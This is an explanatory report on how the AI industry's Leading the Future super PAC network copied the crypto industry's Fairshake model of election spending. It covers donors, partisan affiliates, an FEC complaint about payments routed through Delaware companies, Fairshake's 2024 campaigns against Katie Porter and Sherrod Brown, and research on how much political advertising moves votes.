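# Sludge's comparison of AI industry political spending with crypto's Fairshake super PAC

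## What Sludge reported and how super PACs work

On August 26, 2025, the American news site Sludge published David Moore's *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, a report on how the artificial intelligence industry planned to spend money on the 2026 congressional elections. The day before, a group of technology investors and executives had launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Moore argued that the new group was following a method the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024 through its own super PAC, Fairshake.

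Both super PACs work through partisan affiliates. Fairshake has Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats, and Leading the Future has American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. The terms "Fairshake network" and "Leading the Future network" include these affiliates.

Sludge is a tiny newsroom that covers only money in politics. It published its first stories in June 2018, takes no advertising and is funded mainly by small donations from readers, according to Moore's *Sludge Turns One* (2019). Three people ran it in 2019; Find Your News, a directory of news organizations, lists two, in Brooklyn. When it started, Sludge (2018) told readers that Moore and his co-founder, Donald Shaw, had both been involved with OpenCongress, a site for tracking bills and money in Congress. The staff call their work muckraking, so they approach an industry super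 PAC as critics, but Leading the Future's own launch announcement supports Moore's account of the main facts.

### The launch and the likeness to Fairshake

In that announcement, reprinted by the business site Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the founders described a "national political operation" with more than $100 million "already committed". They listed as supporters the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Federal and state super PACs would support candidates who shared the group's agenda and oppose those who did not, in primaries and general elections. 501(c)(4) nonprofits would develop policy, organize supporters and score legislators. Work would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

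The Republican consultant Zac Moffatt and the Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto, who lead the group, presented the effort as defensive. They told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, and that their group would be "the counterforce". *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted the statement and added that the group hoped to match Fairshake's success.

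Moore pointed to several similarities between the new group and Fairshake. Any interest group with enough money can combine super PACs with 501(c)(4)s and say it will oppose unfriendly candidates, so those similarities alone would show little. The hiring of Vlasto is better evidence, because he had been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023 and knew the crypto operation from within.

The planned scorecards also have a precedent in crypto. Stand With Crypto, a separate organization from Fairshake that the exchange Coinbase founded, had graded candidates on their views of digital assets. The scorecards therefore resemble the crypto industry's whole campaign more than Fairshake itself.

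Moore wrote that the group said it had "amassed" $100 million, but the founders had spoken of commitments, meaning money pledged but not necessarily received. By February 2026, Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz's two founders and others had put $50 million into the super PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). But publicity was part of the method, and the announced $100 million reaches every member of Congress whether or not donors have paid it all.

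Others made the same comparison as Sludge, as the Bloomberg headline suggests. Molly White, a long-standing critic of the crypto industry who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, also describes a "crypto playbook" and says it worked in 2024.

### OpenAI or its president

In the summary above the article, Sludge listed OpenAI among the backers. In the article itself, Moore named Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and credited the Wall Street Journal. The article is right and the summary is imprecise, because the money was an executive's own and not the company's. The launch announcement lists the Brockmans among the supporters but not OpenAI. OpenAI later stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026) that it had not donated to any super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into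 its operations.

OpenAI's influence is less clear. Later that month, the news site Transformer reported in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on creating the group. It also quoted text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4). Leamer counted OpenAI among "four separate entities" that funded his project and wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future's spokesman denied this, telling Transformer that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Lehane had been consulted at the start and had no current role.

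Leamer's remark is evidence of how someone inside the operation saw it, but weak evidence that OpenAI paid for anything. Public filings can't fully settle whether it did, because a 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to name its donors. The safest description is that OpenAI's president, Brockman, is a backer and that its chief lobbyist helped at the beginning.

### Ron Conway's break and return

Moore opened his report with a quarrel between donors. Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel, is a major Democratic donor who had also invested in at least ten crypto companies, including Coinbase, as Gerut (2024) noted in *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies*. He gave Fairshake $500,000 in December 2023, according to The Block's *Key Democratic patron Ron Conway departs from top crypto super PAC Fairshake*.

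Conway broke with the Fairshake network in August 2024, after it announced that it would spend $12 million to support Bernie Moreno, the Republican challenger to Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown, who lost that November, chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted crypto. Nobody had warned Conway, who was due to discuss digital assets with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, the day after the announcement. In emails that Politico published, Conway called the decision a "slap in the face" to Schumer and himself, and asked, "How shortsighted and stupid can you possibly be?" He wrote that he was finished with the group because he and its members did not share values. According to Gizmodo, the targets of his anger included Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and the chief executives of Coinbase and the payments company Ripple.

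Conway objected partly out of wounded pride, but he also believed that spending $12 million against one of Schumer's own senators would hurt the chances of a crypto bill. Schumer was trying to pass that bill in the Senate during the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Conway and the other donors all wanted friendly legislation but disagreed about whether attacking a critic would help it pass.

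A year later, the Leading the Future announcement listed Conway as a backer alongside Andreessen Horowitz. Moore wrote that Conway "seems to have mended fences" with the firm's founders, a reasonable inference from the list of backers. The episode also shows a difficulty for any fund that tries to work with both parties, since its largest and most visible attack will target a member of one party, and some of its donors will belong to that party.

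### What the law allows

Federal law bars companies and labor unions from giving their own funds to candidates. They may set up an ordinary political action committee, or PAC, which can accept up to $5,000 a year from each person and give up to $5,000 to a candidate for each election. A super PAC may raise unlimited funds on the condition that it does not contribute to candidates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024).

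A super PAC makes independent expenditures, which is money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Spenders report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law. If a group produces an advertisement in consultation with a candidate, or at the candidate's request or suggestion, the law treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

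Two court rulings, about nine weeks apart in early 2010, created this arrangement. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it on demand close to the 2008 primaries. The law then barred corporations from spending their general funds this way. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in January 2010. According to the FEC's summary of the opinion, the Court held that independent expenditures, including those by corporations, do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of it, so preventing corruption could not justify the ban. The Court left in place the disclosure requirements for such spending and the ban on corporate contributions to candidates.

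SpeechNow.org was a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent expenditures, but each could contribute only $5,000. In March 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington extended the Supreme Court's reasoning that independent spending cannot corrupt. It held that donations to a group that only makes independent expenditures cannot corrupt either, so the limit violated the First Amendment. The court upheld the reporting requirements, according to the FEC's account of the case. The ruling concerned gifts from individuals, but the FEC has since confirmed that super PACs may also take unlimited sums from companies and unions. Foreign nationals, federal contractors and national banks may not give, as the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* explains. A technology company not covered by these bans may therefore give a super PAC any amount, even though it may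 not give money to a candidate.

The premise that independent spending cannot corrupt has always had opponents. The trial judge in SpeechNow found that nominally independent groups in the 2004 elections were well placed to sell access to politicians. More recently, the law professor Lawrence Lessig has challenged the premise in a case over a Maine citizens' initiative before the federal appeals court for New England, which had not ruled on the question. "Citizens United did not create super PACs," he said outside the court, according to News From The States. He argues that the later SpeechNow decision created them and that other courts are free to reject it.

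On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court removed the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The ruling did not directly benefit super PACs. The justices noted that they were not addressing the separate limits on coordination by outside groups, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down caps on political party spending with candidates*.

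Under tax law, a 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" nonprofit that may lobby without limit and may also campaign, provided that campaigning is not its primary activity. Its donors generally are not made public, as Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. An organization with both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4) can therefore put its election spending through the super PAC, where donors appear in public reports, and its advertising about legislation through the nonprofit, where they usually do not. Leading the Future's founders called this "maximum flexibility". Build American AI took the nonprofit role. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it would run advertisements about the industry's legislative program while the super PAC spent on the midterm races.

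### Why a primary can decide a seat

Much of this money goes into primaries, which determine the candidates who reach the general election in November. In a safe seat, one party is almost certain to win in November, so the winner of that party's primary will in practice hold the seat. Most seats in the House of Representatives are safe. In February 2026, the Cook Political Report, which rates congressional races, considered only 18 of the 435 seats toss-ups, its analyst David Wasserman said in OPB's *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* (2026). According to the same article, primaries would effectively decide more than 90 percent of races.

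Few people vote in primaries. Cerrone (2026) calculated in *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans* that 7 percent of voters had in effect chosen 87 percent of the House in 2024. He works for Unite America, which campaigns for nonpartisan primaries and so has an interest in this finding, but Wasserman's ratings support the same conclusion. An advertising budget too small to be noticed in a presidential race can reach all of a primary's voters many times. The candidates also usually belong to the same party, so voters cannot use party labels to tell them apart.

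Unite America's director, Nick Troiano, told Michigan Public in *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* (2026) that the only threat to an officeholder's reelection is a primary challenger from the ideological extreme. His point was about ideology, but an industry with a large super PAC can also threaten incumbents in primaries, and those with no challenger yet may take note.

### What the industries wanted, and the model to compare

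The crypto industry wanted Congress to pass favorable rules, above all the Clarity Act, a bill that would put most digital tokens under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The AI industry's main aim was federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate rejected shortly before Leading the Future appeared.

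The Fairshake model, then, is to raise a large fund, publicize it, attack a few critics and support friendly candidates of both parties, in order to change how Congress treats one industry. It has five parts on which the AI network can be set against it:

- donors and structure, meaning who pays and through which legal vehicles;
- attacks on critics, where a few expensive defeats may serve as a warning to everyone else;
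- advertising, including whether the advertisements mention the industry at all;
- support for likely winners, which produces grateful members and a high win rate, the share of races in which the group's side won, however safe the seat;
- influence on Congress, the purpose of the other four and the hardest to trace back to them.

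## Donors, staff and legal structure of the two networks

In both networks, donors give to the main super PAC, which transfers funds to an affiliate for one party. The affiliate then pays firms to produce and place advertisements in a particular race. The AI network copied this arrangement closely, but it has a different mix of donors, and the way its affiliates pay their suppliers has drawn a formal complaint.

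### From donor to race

In August 2026, Protect Progress spent $94,763.80 on mail supporting Representative Jake Auchincloss in a Democratic primary in Massachusetts. In *The Crypto Money in Our Primary Comes From Trump's Tech Allies*, Poulos (2026) traced the money to the donors behind Protect Progress's parent, Fairshake, which gets nearly all its funding from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz. Poulos was running for the same seat and had a motive to embarrass Auchincloss, but he worked from public filings and press reports.

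Think Big ran an online advertisement for Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Utah. The money came from Leading the Future, which relies on funding from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. Think Big pays for almost everything through a company called Lantern Production Consultants.

The disclosure line on an advertisement names the committee that paid for it, so voters in Utah saw the name Think Big. To trace the funding to Greg Brockman, they would have had to look up Think Big in the FEC's public database, notice the transfers from Leading the Future and then look up that group's donors.

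The law does not require a separate affiliate for each party, since one super PAC may support both. Fairshake itself had spent $13.2 million on elections in the 2026 cycle by late July, according to Duong (2026), a researcher at Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter regulation of finance. Leading the Future had spent nothing in its own name. It more likely uses affiliates because much of the money goes into primaries, where praise from a group that also helps the other party could hurt a candidate. Leading the Future paid for both the Utah advertisement and one from American Mission in Texas, which Koltai (2026) compared in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for Bellingcat. The Utah advertisement praised McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, while the Texas one called the Republican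 Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

Duong points out that the Republican affiliates, Defend American Jobs and American Mission, have patriotic names, while the Democratic ones, Protect Progress and Think Big, have more abstract names. American Mission and Think Big describe their mission on their websites in almost the same words, with "Republican" in one and "Democratic" in the other.

Separate affiliates also let donors choose a party. Ron Conway, who left Fairshake in 2024 when it spent against a Democratic senator, gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, the Democratic affiliate, and so avoided funding the Republican one, American Mission. A company that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission. Both sums are small compared with the transfers from Leading the Future.

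### What Fairshake raised, spent and kept

Published totals for Fairshake in the 2024 cycle range from about $130 million to $245 million. The lowest figures count only money spent on elections, and they roughly agree. White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*, gives $130 million, Duong gives $131 million across 71 congressional races, and Moore (2026), in *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*, gives more than $133 million.

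White reports that Fairshake had $64 million left unspent. Adding that to its spending implies that the network raised somewhat less than $200 million, before overheads. The known gifts fit this estimate. By late 2024, Coinbase had given $86 million, Ripple $45 million and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz $44 million, a total of $175 million, according to figures that Poulos took from Sludge. Smaller donors gave the rest.

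A total of $245 million is about $50 million too high for either measure, probably because of double counting. When Fairshake transfers $10 million to an affiliate, the money appears in both committees' receipts, so adding up all three committees' receipts counts it twice. White warns on her tracking site, *Tech Influence Watch*, that contributions, PAC funds and election spending are the same money at three stages. Her figures for PAC funds include transfers and cash left over from earlier cycles. Gifts received after the 2024 election for use in 2026 could also inflate a total for 2024.

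Fairshake started the 2026 cycle with the $64 million and had added $129 million by early 2026, for a total of $193 million. White attributes $56 million of the new money to Coinbase, $48 million to Ripple and $24 million to Andreessen Horowitz. Duong, who started counting on January 1, 2025, reports only $106.2 million in new money. Nearly all the difference is in the gifts from Coinbase and Ripple, so some of those probably came in the last weeks of 2024. If so, they may also appear in the donor totals for the 2024 cycle, and adding the two sets together could count them twice.

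Fairshake and its affiliates did more than half of their 2026 election spending after July 28. They had spent $67.7 million by that date, according to Duong, and $154.7 million by November 11, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* (2026), which compiles FEC filings. About two thirds of the total, $105 million, went through Defend American Jobs, the network's Republican affiliate. Protect Progress spent $30.3 million and Fairshake itself spent $19.4 million.

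### Why Leading the Future did not have $125 million

The usual figure for Leading the Future is $125 million. Moore describes it as "announced funding", and it was indeed a claim about pledges. But the same number also turns up as money received. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that presses for stricter enforcement of campaign finance law, listed the donors in a complaint to the FEC:

- Marc Andreessen, $25 million;
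- Ben Horowitz, $25 million;
- their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million;
- Greg Brockman, $12.5 million;
- Anna Brockman, $12.5 million;
- Perplexity, $100,000.

The list adds up to $125.1 million, but it almost certainly counts the same $50 million twice, once under the firm and once under its two founders. Duong, who also used FEC data, found that the group had raised $75.1 million by the end of March 2026, exactly $50 million less. He found that the firm and its founders had given $74 million to crypto and AI committees combined. Subtracting the $24 million that went to Fairshake leaves $50 million for Leading the Future, not the $100 million listed.

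Later accounts of the group's cash support the lower figure. Koltai also gives $125 million as the sum received, but reports that Leading the Future had paid out only about $52 million by early November. The whole network had $34 million on hand in its most recent report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Those sums total at most $86 million, and less if part of the $34 million is unspent money that the affiliates had received from the parent. Donors may have given more after March, but the accounts did not show anything close to another $50 million.

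The group had collected perhaps two thirds of the money it announced, but because the false total matches the announced one, the filings seem to show that donors had paid everything they promised. The gap was larger at Fellowship PAC, a newer crypto group separate from Fairshake. It announced $100 million in commitments in September 2025 and reported no receipts by the end of that year. By mid-2026 it had raised $11 million, by Duong's count.

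Leading the Future's affiliates had spent $38.7 million through their two main suppliers by late October 2026. That total, which includes polling and consultants as well as advertisements, is under a third of what Fairshake spent in 2024, its first election cycle. Koltai found that Leading the Future had sent $20 million to each affiliate, so it split its money much more evenly between the parties than Fairshake did in 2026.

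The table sets the two networks side by side. Sums are in US dollars, and the 2026 cycle began in January 2025.

| | Fairshake network | Leading the Future network | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2023 | August 2025; Think Big followed in October | Poulos; Campaign Legal Center |
| Republican affiliate | Defend American Jobs | American Mission | Duong |
| Democratic affiliate | Protect Progress | Think Big | Duong |
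| Linked nonprofits | Cedar Innovation Foundation (same spokesman); Stand With Crypto (an ally that Coinbase launched) | Build American AI | White; Moore; Campaign Legal Center |
| Main donors, 2024 cycle | Coinbase $86M; Ripple $45M; founders of Andreessen Horowitz $44M | None: not yet founded | Poulos |
| Raised, 2024 cycle | Just under $200M (spending plus leftover cash) | None | Calculated from White and Moore |
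| Spent, 2024 cycle | $130M to $133M | None | White; Duong; Moore |
| Carried into 2026 cycle | $64M | None | White |
| Main donors, 2026 cycle | Coinbase $56M; Ripple $48M; Andreessen Horowitz $24M | Andreessen Horowitz and founders $50M; Greg and Anna Brockman $25M | White; Duong |
| New money, 2026 cycle | $129M by early 2026 | $75.1M by March 2026; at most about $86M by the autumn | White; Duong; calculated from Koltai and Bot Mutiny |
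| Spent, 2026 cycle | $154.7M on elections by November 11 | $38.7M through two suppliers by late October | PaidForPolitics; Bot Mutiny |

### Shared people and shared money

Josh Vlasto, who has spoken for Fairshake and helps lead Leading the Future, is the clearest link between the networks. He is also treasurer of Think Big, which makes him legally responsible for its reports to the FEC. White adds that he speaks for the Cedar Innovation Foundation, a crypto 501(c)(4) that dates from early 2023 and is backed by Coinbase, among others, according to CNBC. She infers that Cedar's donors overlap with Fairshake's, which is plausible, though sharing a spokesman doesn't prove it.

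Vlasto previously worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, the former New York governor. His co-leader, Zac Moffatt, was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee (Fortune, 2025).

Andreessen Horowitz is the main financial link between the two networks. In the 2026 cycle it supplied about a fifth of Fairshake's new money, as the smallest of its three large donors, and about two thirds of what the AI network, Leading the Future, had raised by March. Its gifts to crypto committees fell from about $47 million in 2024 to about $25 million. Duong cites a New York Times finding that the firm was the largest spender of the 2026 cycle, with $115.5 million in donations to groups including Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc.

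The two networks have also backed some of the same candidates. In New York, for example, Protect Progress and Think Big both spent to support Representative Ritchie Torres in his primary. Shared staff and a shared donor would make it easy to arrange such overlap, which is legal because the ban on coordination covers only dealings with candidates and parties. But the overlap may only mean that both industries favored Torres.

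### Companies on one side, an executive and investors on the other

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) concluded that AI donors were "closely tracking" the crypto industry's model. This is a fair description of the committees but a less accurate one of the donors.

Coinbase and Ripple gave to Fairshake as companies. Both were fighting lawsuits by the Securities and Exchange Commission during the 2024 campaign and stood to benefit directly from friendlier rules. The AI network has almost no money from companies that build AI, only $100,000 from Perplexity. A third of what the network had raised by March came from Greg and Anna Brockman, and the rest from an investment firm and its founders.

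The filings credit the $50 million to Andreessen and Horowitz as well as to their firm, so it is hard to say how much of it was personal. According to Reuters, as cited by Poulos, the firm gave more than $81 million to crypto and AI committees, while the two men personally gave only about $4 million each, mostly to MAGA Inc. On that evidence, the Brockmans are the only large donors to Leading the Future who clearly gave their own money.

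OpenAI can say that it has given nothing to any super PAC, but Coinbase cannot, because it has funded Fairshake. The AI network has two main sources of money and would lose much of its funding if either lost interest. Fairshake relies almost as heavily on three sources, but two of them are companies whose interest in crypto law will outlast any one executive.

The crypto industry was also more united at the start, when its largest companies pooled their money in Fairshake. AI companies have funded separate groups. Meta set up its own for state elections and pledged $65 million to them, while Anthropic funded a nonprofit in the rival Public First network. Campaign Legal Center's estimate that AI donors gave over $180 million includes both sides of that rivalry, so it is a poor measure of Leading the Future's size.

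Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, the founders of the crypto exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024 and nothing in the following cycle. They put more than $21 million into Digital Freedom Fund, which openly supports Trump's agenda, and the exchange Kraken moved its money there too. White attributes the new partisan groups to frustration with Fairshake's support for Democrats. With Conway's earlier departure, Fairshake has now lost donors on both sides by working with both parties.

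Leading the Future also gained a Republican competitor in March 2026, when Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit close to Trump's AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, appeared and promised to spend more than $100 million. The AI industry was therefore divided before its first election, whereas crypto donors split along party lines only after their companies had won one together.

### The Delaware companies

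Leading the Future's donors appear in public filings, but most of the firms that work for it do not. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge Media Group since December 2025, and Think Big $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants. These payments made up most of the network's expenses for the year.

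Campaign Legal Center had complained about the two companies to the FEC on May 5, 2026, when the payments still totaled about $10.6 million. Both are limited liability companies registered in Delaware on the same day, October 30, 2025. They use mailbox services in Nevada as their addresses and have no websites, and the watchdog could find no clients for them outside the network. American Mission had paid Summit Ridge more than 94 percent of its total spending, and Think Big had paid Lantern almost 97 percent. In return, Lantern supposedly provided polling, research, television and print advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting, a range that a single new firm would seldom cover.

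Federal law requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. The committee does not always have to name the subcontractors of the firms it hires. In a 1983 opinion, the FEC allowed Walter Mondale's presidential campaign to report only its media firm, mainly because the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated with it at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern do not meet these criteria and that the super PACs must therefore name the firms that did the work.

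It cites several cases in which the FEC took that view. In one, Louis "Woody" Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign in Louisiana paid for automated phone calls through its media firm. Jenkins admitted that he did so to hide his use of a company with ties to the white supremacist David Duke. In another, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consulting firm to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. Both campaigns settled with the FEC.

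A more recent case went the other way. Campaign Legal Center had accused Donald Trump's 2020 campaign of hiding its real suppliers behind two firms connected to campaign officials, including American Made Media Consultants, which received much of the money. In Campaign Legal Center (2022), a lawsuit over the FEC's handling of the matter, the group put the total at more than $750 million. Three commissioners had voted to dismiss the accusation. In their view, a committee has to report the suppliers paid by a firm it hires only if that firm is a mere conduit to an intended recipient. Under that reading, the AI super PACs would have a defense if Summit Ridge and Lantern do any real work, such as planning campaigns and choosing subcontractors.

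There is strong evidence that the two companies exist to serve the network, but the evidence about their purpose is circumstantial, since Campaign Legal Center doesn't know who owns them or which firms they paid. Shanna Ports, one of its lawyers, told The Intercept only that it was "possible" the real suppliers did not want their names in FEC reports. A Democratic consultant might well prefer that clients not know about work for an AI super PAC. More seriously, a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC could help them coordinate illegally, and outsiders can look for such cases only if they know whom the super PAC pays.

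Birnbaum (2026) reports in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with campaign finance law. Leading the Future also told Wired that its methods were legal, but it did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC issued no ruling before the election, and in October 2026 it had too few commissioners to act on complaints.

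Nine days after its complaint about the AI super PACs, Campaign Legal Center filed another making the same accusation against Lead Left PAC, a weeks-old group that was advertising in Democratic primaries. *Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes payments of more than $2.4 million through two new companies.

Campaign Legal Center's complaint contains no comparable allegation against Fairshake, and White, Moore and Duong describe no such practice in their accounts of the crypto network's money. However, they focused on its donors and races and did not examine its suppliers. Leading the Future therefore seems to have added this practice itself, but only a search of Fairshake's payment records could confirm that.

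## Attacking critics in 2024: Katie Porter, Sherrod Brown and the crypto industry

In 2024 the Fairshake network put more than a third of its election spending into defeating two Democrats. It spent about $10 million against Representative Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California, and about $40 million to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Both lost, the crypto industry took credit, and the two races established Fairshake's reputation. Porter would probably have lost anyway, but in Ohio the spending may have accounted for a good part of the winning margin.

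### Katie Porter

Porter, a Democrat from Orange County, gave up her House seat to run for an open Senate seat. Fairshake reportedly opposed her because it saw her as a potential ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, according to FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake*. Warren was Porter's mentor and a vocal skeptic of crypto.

The advertisements began about three weeks before the March 5 primary. The first video attacked Porter's fundraising. In a statement quoted in CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024), Fairshake said she had taken "campaign cash from the big banks, big pharma, and big oil". Her campaign called this misinformation from billionaires and corporate interests. The Sacramento Bee checked the claims and found the advertisements misleading, according to a CoinDesk story copied by cryptonewz (2024).

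Fairshake had spent more than $6 million by February 28. It then added social media ads urging crypto owners to vote against Porter, as Axios' *Scoop: Crypto super PAC unloads on Porter in California* (2024) reported. Crypto owners tend to be young, and Porter depended on younger voters. Fairshake's spending passed $10 million by the end of the campaign. In the final days, television and social media ads called Porter a fake, an actor and a hypocrite, according to The Columbian's *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary*.

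Porter came third with about 15 percent of the vote. Representative Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Steve Garvey, a Republican and former baseball star, each won nearly 32 percent and went on to the November election. Fairshake and Porter both had reasons to say that the spending had worked. Fairshake boasted that Porter's alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress", while Porter blamed "billionaires spending millions to rig this election".

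### Sherrod Brown

Brown had a much longer record on crypto. He led the Senate Banking Committee from 2021 until he left office, and crypto bills made little progress there. He held several hearings on how digital currencies could harm consumers and how they were used in crime, and he warned that they opened the door to money laundering. When a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed exchange FTX, in 2023, Brown said Congress could not "let the crypto industry write its own rulebook". In *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies*, the Associated Press reporter Cappelletti describes him as one of Washington's toughest critics of digital assets.

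The network had announced $12 million for Brown's Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, a car dealer with a blockchain business, and that sum grew quickly. *Crypto Lobbyists Spending $800,000 per Day in TV Ads* (Devitt, 2024) cites a Rolling Stone report that crypto groups planned to spend $32 million between August 22 and the end of September. By September 26 the figure had reached $40 million, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto PACs Dominate Ohio Senate Race Spending $40M on Sherrod Brown's Foe* (2024).

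The final amount was $40,134,927. All of it went through Defend American Jobs and counts as support for Moreno, according to *Ohio*, a page on Molly White's site Follow the Crypto. The industry chose Ohio to remove a critic, Brown, but it spent the money promoting his opponent rather than attacking him.

Moreno needed the help, having raised about $6.8 million in the second quarter of 2024 to Brown's $12.8 million, according to WYSU's *Incumbent Ohio Sen. Brown outraises challenger Moreno by nearly double* (2024). But $40 million was about a tenth of the cost of the race, which Public News Service (2024) put at more than $400 million. WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, spent $72.3 million opposing Moreno, according to ProPublica's *Win Senate Independent Expenditures*.

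Brown lost by 3.6 percentage points, or about 206,000 votes. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that Washington had learned that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". He later told Cappelletti that the race had shown that opposing crypto was politically unpopular. Josh Vlasto, speaking for Fairshake, said voters had found the agenda of Brown and Warren "deeply out of touch with Ohio values".

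The result can't support those statements about public opinion, because the network's advertisements rarely mentioned crypto. In a Pew survey that Cappelletti cites, 55 percent of American adults called cryptocurrency a "very risky" investment. Armstrong's claim about careers is more plausible, since it requires only that the money changed votes, whatever voters thought of crypto.

### Other targets, and two Democrats the network helped

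Fairshake also advertised in the House primaries in which Jamaal Bowman of New York and Cori Bush of Missouri, both progressive Democrats, lost their seats. Wesleyan Media Project's *Dark Money on TV in the 2024 Elections* (2025) includes both races. A pro-Israel super PAC spent far more in each race, so Fairshake's effect on the results is hard to isolate.

Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state* reports that the network spent about $10 million each on two Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. Both won. Slotkin's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had also tried to win over the industry. In 2017 he said criminals accounted for nearly all use of Bitcoin, but by 2024 he had changed his position. White recounts that when the money went to Slotkin anyway, Rogers complained that a few million dollars could evidently turn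 an F on Stand With Crypto's scorecards into an A.

Fairshake supported Slotkin and Gallego, Democrats running in two of the closest states, and could cite this as proof that it opposed critics of crypto rather than Democrats in general. But the network spent twice as much on Moreno as on the two of them combined, and his victory helped Republicans take control of the Senate.

### How much advertising moves votes

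Political scientists have found that campaign advertising has small effects, and some have argued that it has none in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments that compared voters contacted by a campaign with similar voters who were not. The average effect on the choice of candidate was zero, and nine more experiments of their own gave the same average.

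Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most people vote by party, and few learn anything from a campaign that would make them switch. Mother Jones noted in a summary of the paper that campaigns did persuade some voters early on, but the effect wore off by Election Day. The nine new experiments tested personal contact, such as canvassing. There was less evidence on television, and Kalla and Broockman wrote that more would be welcome.

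*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, including 331 for the Senate. Campaigns advertise where they expect to do well, so simply comparing places with many and few advertisements would be misleading. The researchers therefore also compared neighboring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. Voters in these counties tend to be similar but see different numbers of political advertisements.

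In Senate races, a candidate who aired 100 more advertisements than the opponent over the last two months of the campaign gained between 0.04 and 0.06 percentage points of the two-party vote. A lead of 1,000 advertisements added about half a point. The effect in presidential races was less than half as large, probably because voters already have firm opinions of the candidates. In one set of surveys, 20 percent of respondents could not rate the Senate candidates, compared with 1 percent for the presidential candidates. Sides and colleagues estimated that gaining one vote in a Senate race cost about $200 at 2016 advertising prices. They found that advertisements in September and October affected the result, while those in the summer did not.

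These findings conflict less with Kalla and Broockman's than they seem to. An effect of 0.05 points per 100 advertisements is close to zero for any single voter, but tens of thousands of advertisements can still change a close result.

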